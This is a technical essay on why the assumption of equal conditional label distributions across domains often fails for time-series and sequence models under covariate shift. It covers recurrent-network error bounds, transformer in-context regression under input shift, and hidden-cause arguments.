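# Why the assumption of equal conditional distributions across domains fails for sequence models under covariate shift

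## What it means for the conditional distribution to be equal across domains

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, and a time-series classifier is a model that assigns a category to a stretch of one, called a window. A standard example is recognising what a person is doing from a wrist sensor. A smartwatch records acceleration and rotation many times a second, software cuts the recording into short windows, and the classifier labels each one as walking, sitting, cycling and so on. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation on Time Series Representations* (Mussard, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) uses two activity datasets, each with windows of 128 time steps and six possible activities. One dataset has nine measurement channels and the other has three, so even the smaller windows contain 384 numbers each.

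People who train such a classifier seldom have recordings from everyone who will wear the watch, so they train it in some settings and use it in others. A domain is one of these settings, for example one wearer, one device, or one machine running at one speed. The source domain supplies the labelled training data, and the target domain is where people use the model. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), a set of ten time-series benchmarks, splits an activity dataset into five domains, one per device, because phone and watch sensors are often poorly calibrated and everyday use adds more bias.

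When a model works on the source domain but fails on the target, the remedy depends on how the two domains differ. The usual first assumption is that the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) describes this as possibly the most popular invariance assumption.

### The joint distribution, split two ways

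Write X for the window and Y for its label. A domain is then a joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives the probability of every pairing of a window with a label. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y\mid X)\,P(X) = P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y).$$

P(X) describes how often each window occurs, regardless of activity. P(Y|X), called "the conditional" here, gives the probability of each activity for a given window. The joint distribution can also be split into P(Y), the share of time spent on each activity, and P(X|Y), the distribution of signals that each activity produces.

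Four kinds of difference between domains follow from these factors. Covariate shift (a covariate is an input variable) means that P(X) differs while P(Y|X) stays the same. Concept shift means that P(Y|X) differs, whether or not P(X) does. For example, a nearly motionless wrist comes from sitting in one wearer and from cycling with hands on the handlebars in another. Label shift means that P(Y) differs while P(X|Y) stays the same, as when an office worker sits more than a nurse but both produce the same signals when they sit. Class-conditional shift means that P(X|Y) differs, as when an older wearer walks with a shorter, slower arm swing.

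By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y)P(Y)/P(X), so a change in P(Y) or P(X|Y) will usually change P(Y|X) too. Covariate shift is the special case where changes in the terms on the right cancel, so P(Y|X) stays the same.

Suppose that 90% of source windows with a particular slow rhythmic swing come from walking and 10% from stirring a pot. Under covariate shift, the target wearer may produce that window ten times as often or a tenth as often, but the split must stay 90 to 10. The split between activities must also match for every other window that both wearers produce.

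Two windows with the same recorded numbers can also come from different movements. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), a collection by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey treats a change of measurement as a separate type of shift. The label depends on some underlying quantity in the same way everywhere, but the model receives only a transformed version of that quantity, and the transformation can differ between training and use. If one watch reads 10% higher than another, the same numbers from both watches come from different movements, so the conditional distribution of the label given those numbers changes. Yet Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, list sensor replacement and recalibration among the typical causes of covariate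 shift because the mechanism behind the data has not changed. For a model whose input is the raw recording, Storkey's classification is the right one. The exception is when the two sensors never produce the same window, in which case the conditional distributions count as equal only because there is no shared window on which to compare them.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states formally that the data determine a conditional probability only for inputs that have some chance of occurring. Where target inputs fall outside the source's range, the source therefore has no definite P(Y|X) to compare with the target's. In the closing discussion of the 2009 collection, Shai Ben-David called the assumption of equal conditional distributions, on its own, "practically vacuous" for a related reason. Training and test samples almost never share an identical input, so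 a training set where every label is 1 and a test set where every label is 0 are consistent with a single fixed labelling rule, provided the two sets come from different regions. He thought the assumption gains content only when one also restricts the possible labelling rules, for example to those that a linear function approximates well.

### When the equality is true by construction

One mechanism does guarantee equal conditionals. Take a single population and keep or drop examples by a rule that depends on the input alone. *TAFFY* (2026), which concerns a model for tabular data, uses this to manufacture shifted environments: pick a random centre μ in the space of inputs and weight each example by b(x), which shrinks exponentially with the distance from x to μ. With Z as the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, the new distribution is

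$$p'(x,y)=\frac{b(x)\,p(x,y)}{Z},\qquad p'(x)=\frac{b(x)\,p(x)}{Z},\qquad p'(y\mid x)=\frac{p'(x,y)}{p'(x)}=p(y\mid x).$$

The weight cancels because it depends only on the input. If it also depended on the label, for example because annotators discarded stair climbing more often than walking, it would not cancel, and the conditional distribution would change.

Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined the term "covariate shift" for this situation in the title of *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The paper covers cases, such as sample surveys and designed experiments, where the observed inputs follow a different distribution from the inputs in the whole population. He showed that with plenty of data, weighting each observation by the ratio of the two input densities gives the best fit when the statistical model is too simple to express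 the truth, and that ordinary unweighted fitting is best when the model is correct. In the 2009 collection, he recalled that the statistician Shun-ichi Amari had asked at a Tokyo workshop why it was called covariate shift at all. Shimodaira took the question as a sign that the name had failed to convey its context. He wrote that statisticians had long studied the subject as selection bias or incomplete data, and that covariate shift was only a special form of it, with a simple structure that made it easy to solve.

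Machine learning researchers then adopted the definition. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) contrasts it with the common assumption that training and future inputs follow the same distribution. The typical application also changed, from surveys to problems such as applying a model trained on one watch wearer's data to another's. In a survey, the sampling justifies treating the conditional distributions as equal, because the respondents and the wider public belong to one population and the surveyor reached some groups more than others. One watch wearer's data is not an uneven sample of another's, so no sampling design justifies the claim that the two share a conditional distribution.

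### What the assumption buys

The appeal is easy to see from the target error, which is what everyone wants to reduce. For a classifier f with loss ℓ, the target error is

$$R_T(f)=\int p_T(x)\sum_y p_T(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\,dx .$$

Unlabelled target recordings are enough to estimate the first factor, p_T(x), and they are easy to collect because the watch produces them automatically. Estimating the second factor, the conditional, normally requires target labels, which are hard to get because somebody has to watch the wearer and write down what happened. If the conditional is the same in both domains, labelled source data can replace the target labels, for instance by reweighting the source examples. Training on labelled source data and unlabelled target data is called unsupervised domain adaptation, and the covariate shift assumption is one of its main justifications.

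Under the strongest reading, no adaptation is needed. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) states the textbook view that a classifier from the source gives valid predictions when applied directly to the target. Storkey's example is a doctor who predicts a person's risk of lung cancer within five years from their smoking habits. Leaving aside confounders and passive smoking, as Storkey does, a public smoking ban changes how common each habit is but doesn't change the risk that goes with a given habit.

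The assumption of equal conditional distributions is useful when target labels are missing, but nobody can check it without those labels. Huang and colleagues work with an upper bound on the target error that adds four terms: the source error, a penalty for model complexity, a measure of how much the candidate models' disagreement differs between source and target inputs, and a term for mismatch in how the two domains assign labels. The disagreement measure can be computed from inputs alone, but they note that the label mismatch cannot be estimated without target labels.

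### Two meanings of "conditional shift"

The term "conditional shift" has two incompatible meanings in the literature. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) uses it for a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) fixed. *TAFFY* (2026) uses it the same way, for a shift that moves the inputs within each class and keeps the class proportions. In *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the exchange of carbon and water between ecosystems and the air, Fries, Jung and colleagues use it for a change in P(Y|X), which the standard definition of covariate shift holds constant. They also use "covariate shift" for any change in P(X), and say explicitly that they do not imply an unchanged P(Y|X).

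Label shift also has other names, which include prior probability shift, target shift and global drift. "Concept drift" usually means concept shift. Storkey uses "domain shift" for the change of measurement described above, but most later authors use it for any difference between domains. For any of these terms, it is safest to check the equation that defines it.

### Three forms of the assumption for sequences

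For a classifier the natural form conditions on the entire input series:

$$P_S(Y\mid X_{1:T}) = P_T(Y\mid X_{1:T}),$$

where S and T as subscripts of P mark source and target, and the T in 1:T is the number of time steps. *Domain Adaptation Under Wireless Network Constraints* (2026) uses this form for telephone-network traffic, where the series might hold the gaps between data packets and the label is voice, data or SMS. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026), which deals with recurrent neural networks, extends it to models that output a sequence: the distribution of the whole output sequence, given the whole input sequence, has to match. Either way, "the whole series" is whatever the author has put into X. A classifier that receives a two-second window conditions on much less than a day's recording, and equality given the day does not imply equality given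 the two seconds.

The assumption takes a different form in forecasting than in classification. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (Wu, Teng and colleagues, 2025) models a forecaster as a function from a window of past observations to the next outcome. Covariate shift then means that the distribution of past windows changes while the rule relating past to future stays the same. This assumption is odd when a model predicts a series only from its own past, because the inputs and outputs are the same quantity at different times.

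Take a series whose distribution doesn't drift within a domain, and slide the window forward by one step. The new window is the old one without its oldest value and with the next value added, and that next value comes from the conditional. The new window must also have the same distribution as the old one. So the distribution of windows has to be one that the conditional reproduces, and for many standard models there is only one such distribution. The simplest example is

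$$x_t = c + a\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,\qquad |a|<1,$$

where the noise ε has variance σ². The long-run mean of the series is c/(1−a) and its variance is σ²/(1−a²). To change either, one has to change a, c or σ, and all three belong to the conditional. Two settled domains with the same next-step rule then have the same inputs, and there is no covariate shift left to correct. Covariate shift can still occur in forecasting when outside variables drive the series, when the series has not settled, or when it can get stuck in one of several regimes.

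Du, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *AdaRNN*, proposed a form that applies within a single series. Under "temporal covariate shift" a series divides into K periods. All segments within a period follow one joint distribution, and for any two periods i and j

$$P_{D_i}(x)\neq P_{D_j}(x)\quad\text{and}\quad P_{D_i}(y\mid x)=P_{D_j}(y\mid x).$$

The number of domains, K, and the boundaries between them are unknown, so the method has to find them. It cuts the series into ten equal parts, tries K = 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10, and places the boundaries greedily so that neighbouring domains differ as much as possible. It treats the most dissimilar split as the worst case, on the reasoning that a model that copes with it should also cope with future data. A recurrent network then learns to forecast, with a penalty for differences between the domains' distributions.

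The argument for the equality is an analogy with the stock market, where financial factors fluctuate while "the economic laws remain unchanged". The equality is part of the definition, and the search for periods does not test it. If an economic law did change at some date, a search for the most dissimilar periods may well put a boundary there, and the method would then treat the two sides as sharing a conditional distribution.

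### Domains that are sources and domains that are stretches of time

Gagnon-Audet and colleagues distinguish "source-domains" from "time-domains", a broader distinction that covers AdaRNN's periods. Their example is a health monitor on a smartwatch. Wrists differ in size and hair from person to person, so each person is a source-domain, and the goal is a predictor unaffected by these differences. Heart rate also differs between night and day in the same person, so the hours form time-domains. A model that relies on the time of day could raise a false alarm when the wearer works a night shift.

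The same data can often be divided into domains in different ways. Fries and colleagues have hourly measurements from 207 towers. In one test they train on 2015 to 2018 and predict later years at the same towers, which makes each tower-year a domain. In another they hold out 40 towers at random, and in a third they hold out the 40 warmest. As one would expect, the gap in P(X) is smallest for later years at the same towers and largest for the warmest towers. The gap in P(Y|X), which they estimate from the rise in error after reweighting the test data to match the training inputs, doesn't follow this order. For evapotranspiration, the water that soil and plants release, it is pronounced in later years at the same towers and smaller across randomly chosen new ones, so keeping the same source doesn't guarantee a stable conditional distribution.

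### The assumption in problem statements of 2026

Current work still makes this assumption. *Domain Adaptation Under Wireless Network Constraints*, from June 2026, lists covariate shift, label shift and concept drift, then considers only covariate shift. Abeywickrama, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Domain Incremental Adaptation of Time-Series Foundation Models*, assume shifts that "preserve the underlying labeling function" and put concept shift out of scope. Their domains include 36 phone users, 20 sleepers and four operating conditions of a machine bearing. The assumption matters in their setting because the classifier must handle every domain without being told which one it faces. If the same window had different correct labels in two domains, the classifier would have to be wrong in one of them.

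Some work uses the other factorisation, which conditions the features on the class. *CPDA* (August 2026) argues that for time series, matching only the overall distribution of learned features across domains is often not enough, and tries to match the distribution within each class.

In September, Mussard and colleagues write "We assume covariate shift" and give both equations. They also allow classes that occur only in the target, which the method has to recognise as unknown. Such classes are hard to reconcile with equal conditionals. For any window that both domains produce, a target-only class has probability zero in the source, so equal conditionals require it to have probability zero in the target too. Every window from an unknown activity would have to be one that the source never produces. Mussard and colleagues also suggest that the model's confidence separates known from unknown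 classes less well in time series than in images. This casts some doubt on the assumption, though overlapping confidence scores do not prove that the windows themselves overlap.

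## How a change in the inputs alone lowers a sequence model's accuracy

If the covariate shift assumption holds exactly, the best possible classifier is the same in both domains. A trained model only approximates that classifier, usually more closely for the kinds of window that were common in training. If the target domain contains more of the other kinds, accuracy falls even though P(Y|X) has not changed.

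### Models too simple for the true rule

Suppose a walking detector receives one number per window, the average strength of the wrist's movement, and can apply only one cut-off to it. For every wearer, a strength below 1 means sitting, 1 to 3 means walking, and above 3 means running. The source wearer's windows are 60% sitting, 35% walking and 5% running. The best rule is "walking whenever the strength is above 1", which misclassifies only the running windows, 5% of the total. A target wearer training for a marathon has windows that are 20% sitting, 35% walking and 45% running, and the same rule misclassifies 45% of them.

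Statisticians call such a model misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true rule. The model must get some inputs wrong, and errors on rare inputs add the least to the average training error. Shimodaira's weighting by the density ratio applies to this case. If the source windows get weights that match the target wearer's proportions, the best rule with a single cut-off becomes "walking whenever the strength is below 3", which misclassifies only sitting and has a 20% error rate. A model with two cut-offs would make no errors for either wearer, so it wouldn't need the weights.

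### Inputs the source never produces

A more flexible model doesn't solve the problem if the source data don't cover the whole input range. If the source wearer never ran, a detector with one cut-off and a detector with two would both have perfect source accuracy, and the training data would give no reason to choose between them.

In *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) make the general point that the model with the lowest expected squared error equals the conditional mean of the label, but only on inputs that the training distribution can produce. On other inputs, its output depends on the architecture, the optimiser and the loss function.

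For transformers, part of that dependence can be proved. A transformer is a network built on attention, which gives each position in a sequence a weighted sum of information from other positions, with weights computed from the sequence. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trained transformers to predict polynomials on inputs between −1 and 1. As the inputs moved beyond that range, the predictions levelled off at fixed limits regardless of the true function. Standard transformers rescale their last internal vector to a limited length before computing the output, so the prediction can never exceed some number B in size. Any polynomial that isn't constant eventually exceeds B in size, so the model must fail for large enough inputs. A classifier outputs probabilities, which are already bounded, so this limit need not make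 it less accurate.

### How a recurrent state amplifies an offset

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a state forward from each step to the next. The simplest version has one state variable:

$$s_t = a\,s_{t-1} + b\,x_t,\qquad |a|<1.$$

Suppose every input in the target domain is higher by a constant d. Write δ for the resulting change in the state. It starts at zero and follows

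$$\delta_t = a\,\delta_{t-1} + b\,d \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta_t = b\,d\,\frac{1-a^t}{1-a}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{b\,d}{1-a}.$$

With b = 1, the state settles 2d away from its source value when a = 0.5 and 10d away when a = 0.9. A larger a makes past inputs affect the state for longer, so a network that needs a long memory also accumulates more of the offset. With a = 0.9, about two thirds of the final change has occurred after ten steps, well within a window of 128.

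The effect of a disturbance depends on how it varies over time as well as on its size. If the offset flips sign at every step, the state with a = 0.9 moves by only about 0.53d, because successive contributions nearly cancel.

If the label depends on the accumulated input, the state should move when the inputs shift. But the output layer, which turns the state into a prediction, learned only from source states. If the source inputs vary independently from step to step with standard deviation σ, and a = 0.9, the state has a standard deviation of about 2.3σ. A constant input offset of one σ is unremarkable at any single step, but it moves the average state by 10σ, more than four of the state's standard deviations. Small shifts in the input can therefore force the output layer to extrapolate.

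### The worst-case gain of an LSTM

Practical recurrent networks have hundreds of interacting state variables, so no single value of *a* describes them. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, by Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang, extends the scalar calculation to the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with "gates". These are functions that determine at each step how much of the old state to keep and how much new input to add.

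Termehchi and colleagues first approximate the trained network with a linear model. They run the network on data, record its inputs x_t and states s_t, and use least squares to find the matrices A and B that best satisfy s_t ≈ A s_{t−1} + B x_t. They justify this with Koopman operator theory, which represents a nonlinear system as a linear one acting on functions of the state. An exact representation generally requires infinitely many functions, but they use only the state variables themselves, which reduces the method to linear regression. They fit each layer separately and combine the results into one large A and B.

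Next they model a domain shift as a disturbance d_t added to the input. Subtracting the undisturbed equation from the disturbed one leaves δ_t = A δ_{t−1} + B d_t, in which the original input no longer appears. What remains is to find the disturbance that this system amplifies most. Control engineers measure that with the H-infinity norm:

$$\|T\|_{H_\infty}=\max_{\omega}\;\sigma_{\max}\!\left(C\,(e^{i\omega}I-A)^{-1}B\right).$$

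Here ω is the frequency of the disturbance, σ_max is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and C selects the top layer's hidden state, the only part that the output layer uses. In the scalar case the norm is |b|/(1−|a|), which is 10 for a = 0.9 and b = 1. The calculation requires a stable system, in which the effect of a disturbance eventually dies out. Termehchi and colleagues assume stability for a well-trained LSTM.

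The error bound follows in a few steps. Let α be the size of the whole disturbance, measured as the square root of its summed squares. The hidden state then deviates by at most ‖T‖α in the same measure. Let G limit how fast the output changes with the hidden state and L how fast the loss changes with the output. Let τ+1 be the number of hidden states that enter each prediction, and let β be the most that the disturbance changes the true outputs. The expected loss then changes by at most

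$$L\left(\beta + G\sqrt{\tau+1}\;\|T\|_{H_\infty}\,\alpha\right).$$

Their proof yields this form. The printed corollary places a bracket differently, so the gain also multiplies β. Squared error has no finite L, so they derive a separate version for it.

The bound can be very loose. A constant offset d held for 96 steps has α = √96·d, or about 9.8d. With a gain of 10, the theorem bounds the state error at any single step by 98d, but the actual error never exceeds 10d.

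In the experiments, a two-layer LSTM was trained to forecast a Californian building's electricity use over the next 24 hours from the previous 96, using one year of hourly readings. The series was then disturbed in nine scenarios, with a maximum hourly disturbance between 0.08 and 2.55 kW. The root-mean-square error rose by 0.05 kW in the mildest scenario and by 2.7 kW in the most extreme. The bound held in all nine scenarios and was tightest when every hour received the maximum disturbance with a random sign. A competing bound, which is valid only when the two distributions are close, stopped applying at about 0.35 kW.

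These scenarios are not clean cases of covariate shift, because the disturbance also altered the hours that the network had to forecast. Part of the rise in error is therefore noise that no forecaster could predict. Termehchi and colleagues classify each scenario as covariate or concept shift by checking whether the correlation between inputs and outputs stays the same. That check is too weak, because doubling every output would change P(Y|X) but leave the correlation the same.

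### A repair without retraining

Their remedy leaves the trained weights unchanged and adds a correction to the input, computed from the previous state as V s_{t−1}. In the scalar system, this changes a to a + bv. With a = 0.9, b = 1 and v = −0.4, the effective a is 0.5, and the gain falls from 10 to 2. However, the correction also acts when there is no disturbance, and the state then loses useful past information faster.

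Termehchi and colleagues therefore choose V to minimise the worst-case gain from the disturbance and the correction's own side effect together, while keeping the system stable. They turn this into a convex problem, which standard software solves reliably. They first reduce the LSTM's 512 state variables to 50 combinations that the input can appreciably influence, which makes the problem manageable. Over ten trials for each kind of disturbance, the correction cut the mean squared error by an average of 75% when the disturbance had a fixed size and by 59% when its size was uniformly random.

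These experiments disturbed the inputs and left the true outputs unchanged. This resembles a sensor fault, which is a change of measurement in Storkey's terms, and it usually changes P(Y|X) for the recorded inputs. Under true covariate shift, a higher input can be a real reason for a higher output. A correction that makes the network less sensitive to offsets would then remove real information, and the experiments don't measure the effect of removing it.

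### What the linear approximation leaves out

A linear system uses the same A for every input, but an LSTM's gates depend on the input. A shift can therefore change how long the state retains the past, which amounts to changing A. The network's outputs also flatten out at extreme values, which can make the true response smaller than the linear one. As a result, the linear approximation can overestimate or underestimate the response.

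Termehchi and colleagues fitted the matrices A and B to states recorded on 876 hours of undisturbed test data. The matrices therefore describe the network in the states that ordinary inputs produce, but a large shift produces different states. The bound has no term for this mismatch, so it is proven only for the linear approximation of the network. The evidence that it also holds for the real network comes from one LSTM and one building.

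The model of the shift is also narrow, because it assumes that the disturbance is independent of the input. Independent noise can move a distribution or spread it out, but it cannot narrow one, as would happen if the wearer were calmer. The model also leaves out rescaling of the inputs, where the change at each step is proportional to the input. Rescaling is a particular problem for attention models.

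### Attention models and in-context regression

Most of the theory for attention under covariate shift concerns in-context regression. The network receives a prompt of examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_M, y_M) followed by a query x_q, and predicts the query's label. The rule linking x to y differs from prompt to prompt while the network's weights stay fixed, so the network has to infer the rule from the examples.

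The set-up is artificial, but it suits the question because the experimenter controls the conditional distribution. If y = w·x without noise and the prompt contains enough examples, the prompt determines the answer, whatever distribution the inputs came from. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz call a change in that distribution "covariate shift over prompts". They point out that adding noise to the labels at test time would not qualify, because it would change the best prediction for a given prompt.

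Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, solved the simplest version exactly. Their transformer has one attention layer and omits the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into positive weights that sum to one. The training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Λ, and every prompt has a new random w. They proved that training by gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, from a suitable starting point, reaches the lowest error this architecture allows. For long training prompts the resulting prediction is

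$$\hat y \approx x_q\cdot\Lambda^{-1}u,\qquad u=\frac{y_1x_1+\dots+y_Mx_M}{M}.$$

Ordinary least squares has the same form, except that it uses the covariance of the inputs in the prompt at hand in place of Λ. The trained network has the training covariance built into its weights. This explains which shifts do harm:

- With a new task w, the average u comes to about Λw. The two covariances cancel, and the prediction is right for any w.
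- With queries from a different distribution, the cancellation is unaffected, because the query is not part of u.
- With all the inputs multiplied by c, u comes to c²Λw, and the prediction is c² times the true value. With doubled inputs, the network predicts four times the correct value.

Varying the covariance during training does not fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave every training prompt its own variances, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. For long prompts, the trained network's average prediction was only one third of the true value, even on new prompts drawn in the same way. The cause is again misspecification, because the architecture uses one fixed matrix in place of Λ⁻¹, and no fixed matrix inverts every covariance. High-variance prompts dominate the squared error, so training settles on a multiplier of one third, which is right only for an input dimension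 whose variance is 3.

### What depth and varied training change

Zhang and colleagues also trained larger networks, which did better. These had the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, and were trained on regression in 20 dimensions. A network trained on one fixed covariance still worked on prompts with random covariances of ordinary size, but it failed when the variances were four or nine times as large. Training on varied covariances improved the results for high variances, but at nine times the variance the network was still less accurate than least squares.

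The one-layer formula amounts to a single step of gradient descent, with a step size tuned to the training covariance. In one dimension, let r be the test variance divided by the training variance. One step predicts r times the true value, leaving a relative error of 1−r. L layers take L steps and leave an error of (1−r)^L. Adding layers therefore shrinks the error toward zero when r is between 0 and 2, but makes it grow exponentially when r is above 2, that is, when the inputs are more than about 1.4 times as large as in training.

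*Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) proves an error bound in many dimensions for looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly. If the test covariance lies between ζ and 2−ζ times the training covariance, for some ζ between 0 and 1, the bound shrinks geometrically with the number of loops, apart from small correction terms. In the experiments of *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023), a looped transformer matched a standard one on the training distribution, but rescaling the inputs could lower its accuracy. The paper attributes this to a bias towards simpler solutions.

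Standard transformers also tolerate only limited changes in their inputs. Pathak, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models*, found that a 12-layer transformer was somewhat robust to inputs scaled by 0.33, 0.5 or 2, but not to much larger changes. When Ahuja and Lopez-Paz shifted the mean of the inputs, their transformers degraded gradually at a shift of two standard deviations in each of the ten input dimensions, and failed at four. A model's rank on the training distribution did not predict its rank under shift.

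More varied training data widens the range of inputs a sequence model handles well. In *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) drew each training prompt's variances at random between 0 and 2. This improved results on four kinds of test covariance that were quite different from those in training, including one with every variance equal to 4 and one with the dimensions rotated. They describe a stored training covariance as a statistical shortcut that varied training makes less useful.

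Prompt length is also part of the input. Zhang and colleagues saw errors jump when a test prompt was longer than any in training, and suspected the positional encodings, the vectors that mark each item's place in the sequence. Liu and colleagues tested this by training on prompts of up to 44 examples and evaluating on prompts of up to 100. Beyond 44 examples, performance dropped sharply with the usual encodings but stayed close to the optimum without them.

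### Results from 2025

Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, restored an approximate softmax to the one-layer model. Its normalisation makes the predictions robust to a shift in the mean of the inputs, but a change in their covariance still does damage. Their remedy is to adjust the attention temperature τ, a number that divides the attention scores, after training. The expected error has the form

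$$\frac{P}{\tau^2}-\frac{Q}{\tau}+R,\qquad\text{with its minimum at}\quad \tau=\frac{2P}{Q}.$$

In the simple rescaling case, where predictions are c² times too large, multiplying the temperature by c² cancels the error. But a single temperature cannot correct the error when inputs grow in some dimensions and shrink in others. Unlabelled target data alone are also not enough to compute the best temperature, because P and Q depend on the task distribution and the test-time noise as well as the inputs.

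*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that shifts in the inputs can lower accuracy much more than shifts in the task, in both linear and nonlinear transformers. The error barely changed for small input shifts but rose steeply past a threshold. The paper attributes the threshold to its input distribution, which is confined to a lower-dimensional subspace, so the same threshold shouldn't be expected in other settings.

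Naim and colleagues found a different kind of abrupt failure. They kept the inputs between −1 and 1 but enlarged the polynomial's coefficients, which changes the labels inside the prompt. The examples still determine the polynomial, so this is also covariate shift over prompts. For straight lines, the model's mean squared error was 0.000009 at the training scale, 0.04 with coefficients up to twice as large, and 27 with coefficients up to ten times as large, while least squares stayed exact.

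This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' proof that changes of task are harmless, because the proof concerns a one-layer model whose predictions are proportional to the labels in the prompt. Larger labels therefore give larger predictions in that model, whereas a standard transformer has the output ceiling described above. The ceiling is only part of the explanation, because a network trained without the final normalisation still showed sharply growing errors. Naim and colleagues also found that under shift the attention weights can concentrate on a few of the examples. Training on a wider range, or rescaling each prompt's labels, changed the size of the errors but not their pattern.

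*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) proves that a transformer pretrained on regression tasks of varying difficulty can reach the best possible error rate on a new task and remain robust to distribution shift. The proof treats the trained network as an approximation to the Bayesian prediction, which averages over all rules, weighting each by how well it fits the prompt and how common it was in pretraining. With enough examples, a Bayesian prediction overcomes a wrong starting assumption.

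Liu and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt that trained networks behave this way under shift. They trained transformers to estimate the noise level in a prompt as well as the label. On the training distribution, the networks came close to the Bayesian optimum. When the noise was much higher than in training, the exact Bayesian calculation still converged on the right noise level as examples accumulated, but the transformers departed from it. The gap was smaller for networks trained on 65,536 tasks than for those trained on 4,096.

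## Hidden causes outside the window make the conditional differ

Everything in the previous section can happen while P(Y|X) stays fixed, but many time-series researchers doubt that it does. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) make the best-known argument in *Transferable Time-Series Forecasting under Causal Conditional Shift*. They argue that each value of a series depends on earlier values, so a tiny initial difference grows over time, and the distribution of the next step given the past varies sharply between domains. They conclude that the covariate shift assumption is very hard to satisfy for time series.

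### The compounding argument

Call the two variables in their example u and v. They follow the rule

$$u_t = 1.5\,u_{t-1},\qquad v_t = 3\,v_{t-1} + 2\,u_{t-1}^3 .$$

In one run both variables start at 1. In the other, u starts at 1.1 and v still starts at 1.

| Step | u, starting at 1 | v | u, starting at 1.1 | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 5 | 1.65 | 5.66 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 21.8 | 2.48 | 26.0 |
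| 3 | 3.38 | 88.0 | 3.71 | 108 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 341 | 5.57 | 427 |
| 5 | 7.59 | 1,282 | 8.35 | 1,626 |

Li and colleagues report final values of 208,403 and 277,303 for v, which do not follow from their printed rule. They do follow if u doubles at each step and the cube has a weight of 32, so the constants probably changed between drafts. The mismatch doesn't affect the argument, because raising the initial u by 10% raises the final v by 27% under the printed rule and by 33% under the other.

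But both runs obey the same rule. Applied to the second run's values at step 4, it gives a next v of 1,626, and the first run would produce the same result if it ever reached those values. Equal conditionals mean that the same past leads to the same distribution of outcomes, and these runs never share a past. The example is covariate shift, in which the input changed and the rule amplified the change in the outcome. A forecaster that knew the rule would make no errors in either run.

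Adding random noise doesn't rescue the argument. If the distribution of the next step given the past is the same in both domains, then so is the distribution two steps ahead, because

$$P(z_{t+2}\mid z_{1:t})=\int P(z_{t+2}\mid z_{1:t+1})\,P(z_{t+1}\mid z_{1:t})\,dz_{t+1},$$

and both factors on the right match. Repeating the step covers any horizon. *Causal forecasting*, which concerns forecasts of what happens after somebody intervenes on a series, reaches a compatible result: if there are no hidden common causes, the problem amounts to learning under covariate shift, with some extra structure.

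Li and colleagues also reject "parent shift", which requires only that the distribution of the next value given its direct causes stay the same, because small changes in the causes still produce large changes in the outcome. But in their model, the direct causes are past values of the series, and the next value depends on the past only through them. Conditioning on the direct causes therefore gives the same distribution as conditioning on the whole past, so parent shift is equivalent to the covariate shift assumption, and the objection fails for the same reason.

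Small differences in the rule itself do compound. If u grows by a factor of 1.6 per step in the target instead of 1.5, it is 7% higher after one step and 38% higher after five. Li and colleagues also give good reasons why rules might differ, such as unequal time lags, offsets and value ranges. In their medical example, the same links between blood glucose, glucagon and insulin hold in everyone, but insulin usually takes longer to respond in older people. They propose assuming only that domains share the causal structure (which variables influence which). *Time Series Domain Adaptation via Latent Invariant Causal Mechanism* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends this assumption to hidden variables.

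The example becomes valid if the forecaster receives only v. Both runs start with v = 1, but the next value is 5 in one and 5.66 in the other. The same input has different outcomes in the two domains because it omits u.

### Averaging over a hidden variable

Write w for the window, y for the label, h for a hidden variable and d for the domain. Suppose that signals and labels arise from h in the same way everywhere, so that P(w,y|h) is the same in every domain. The law of total probability and Bayes' rule give

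$$P_d(y\mid w)=\sum_h P(y\mid w,h)\,P_d(h\mid w),\qquad P_d(h\mid w)=\frac{P(w\mid h)\,P_d(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(w\mid h')\,P_d(h')}.$$

On the right, only P_d(h), the frequency of each value of the hidden variable, differs between domains. That difference is enough to change the conditional on the left, even though every mechanism stays fixed.

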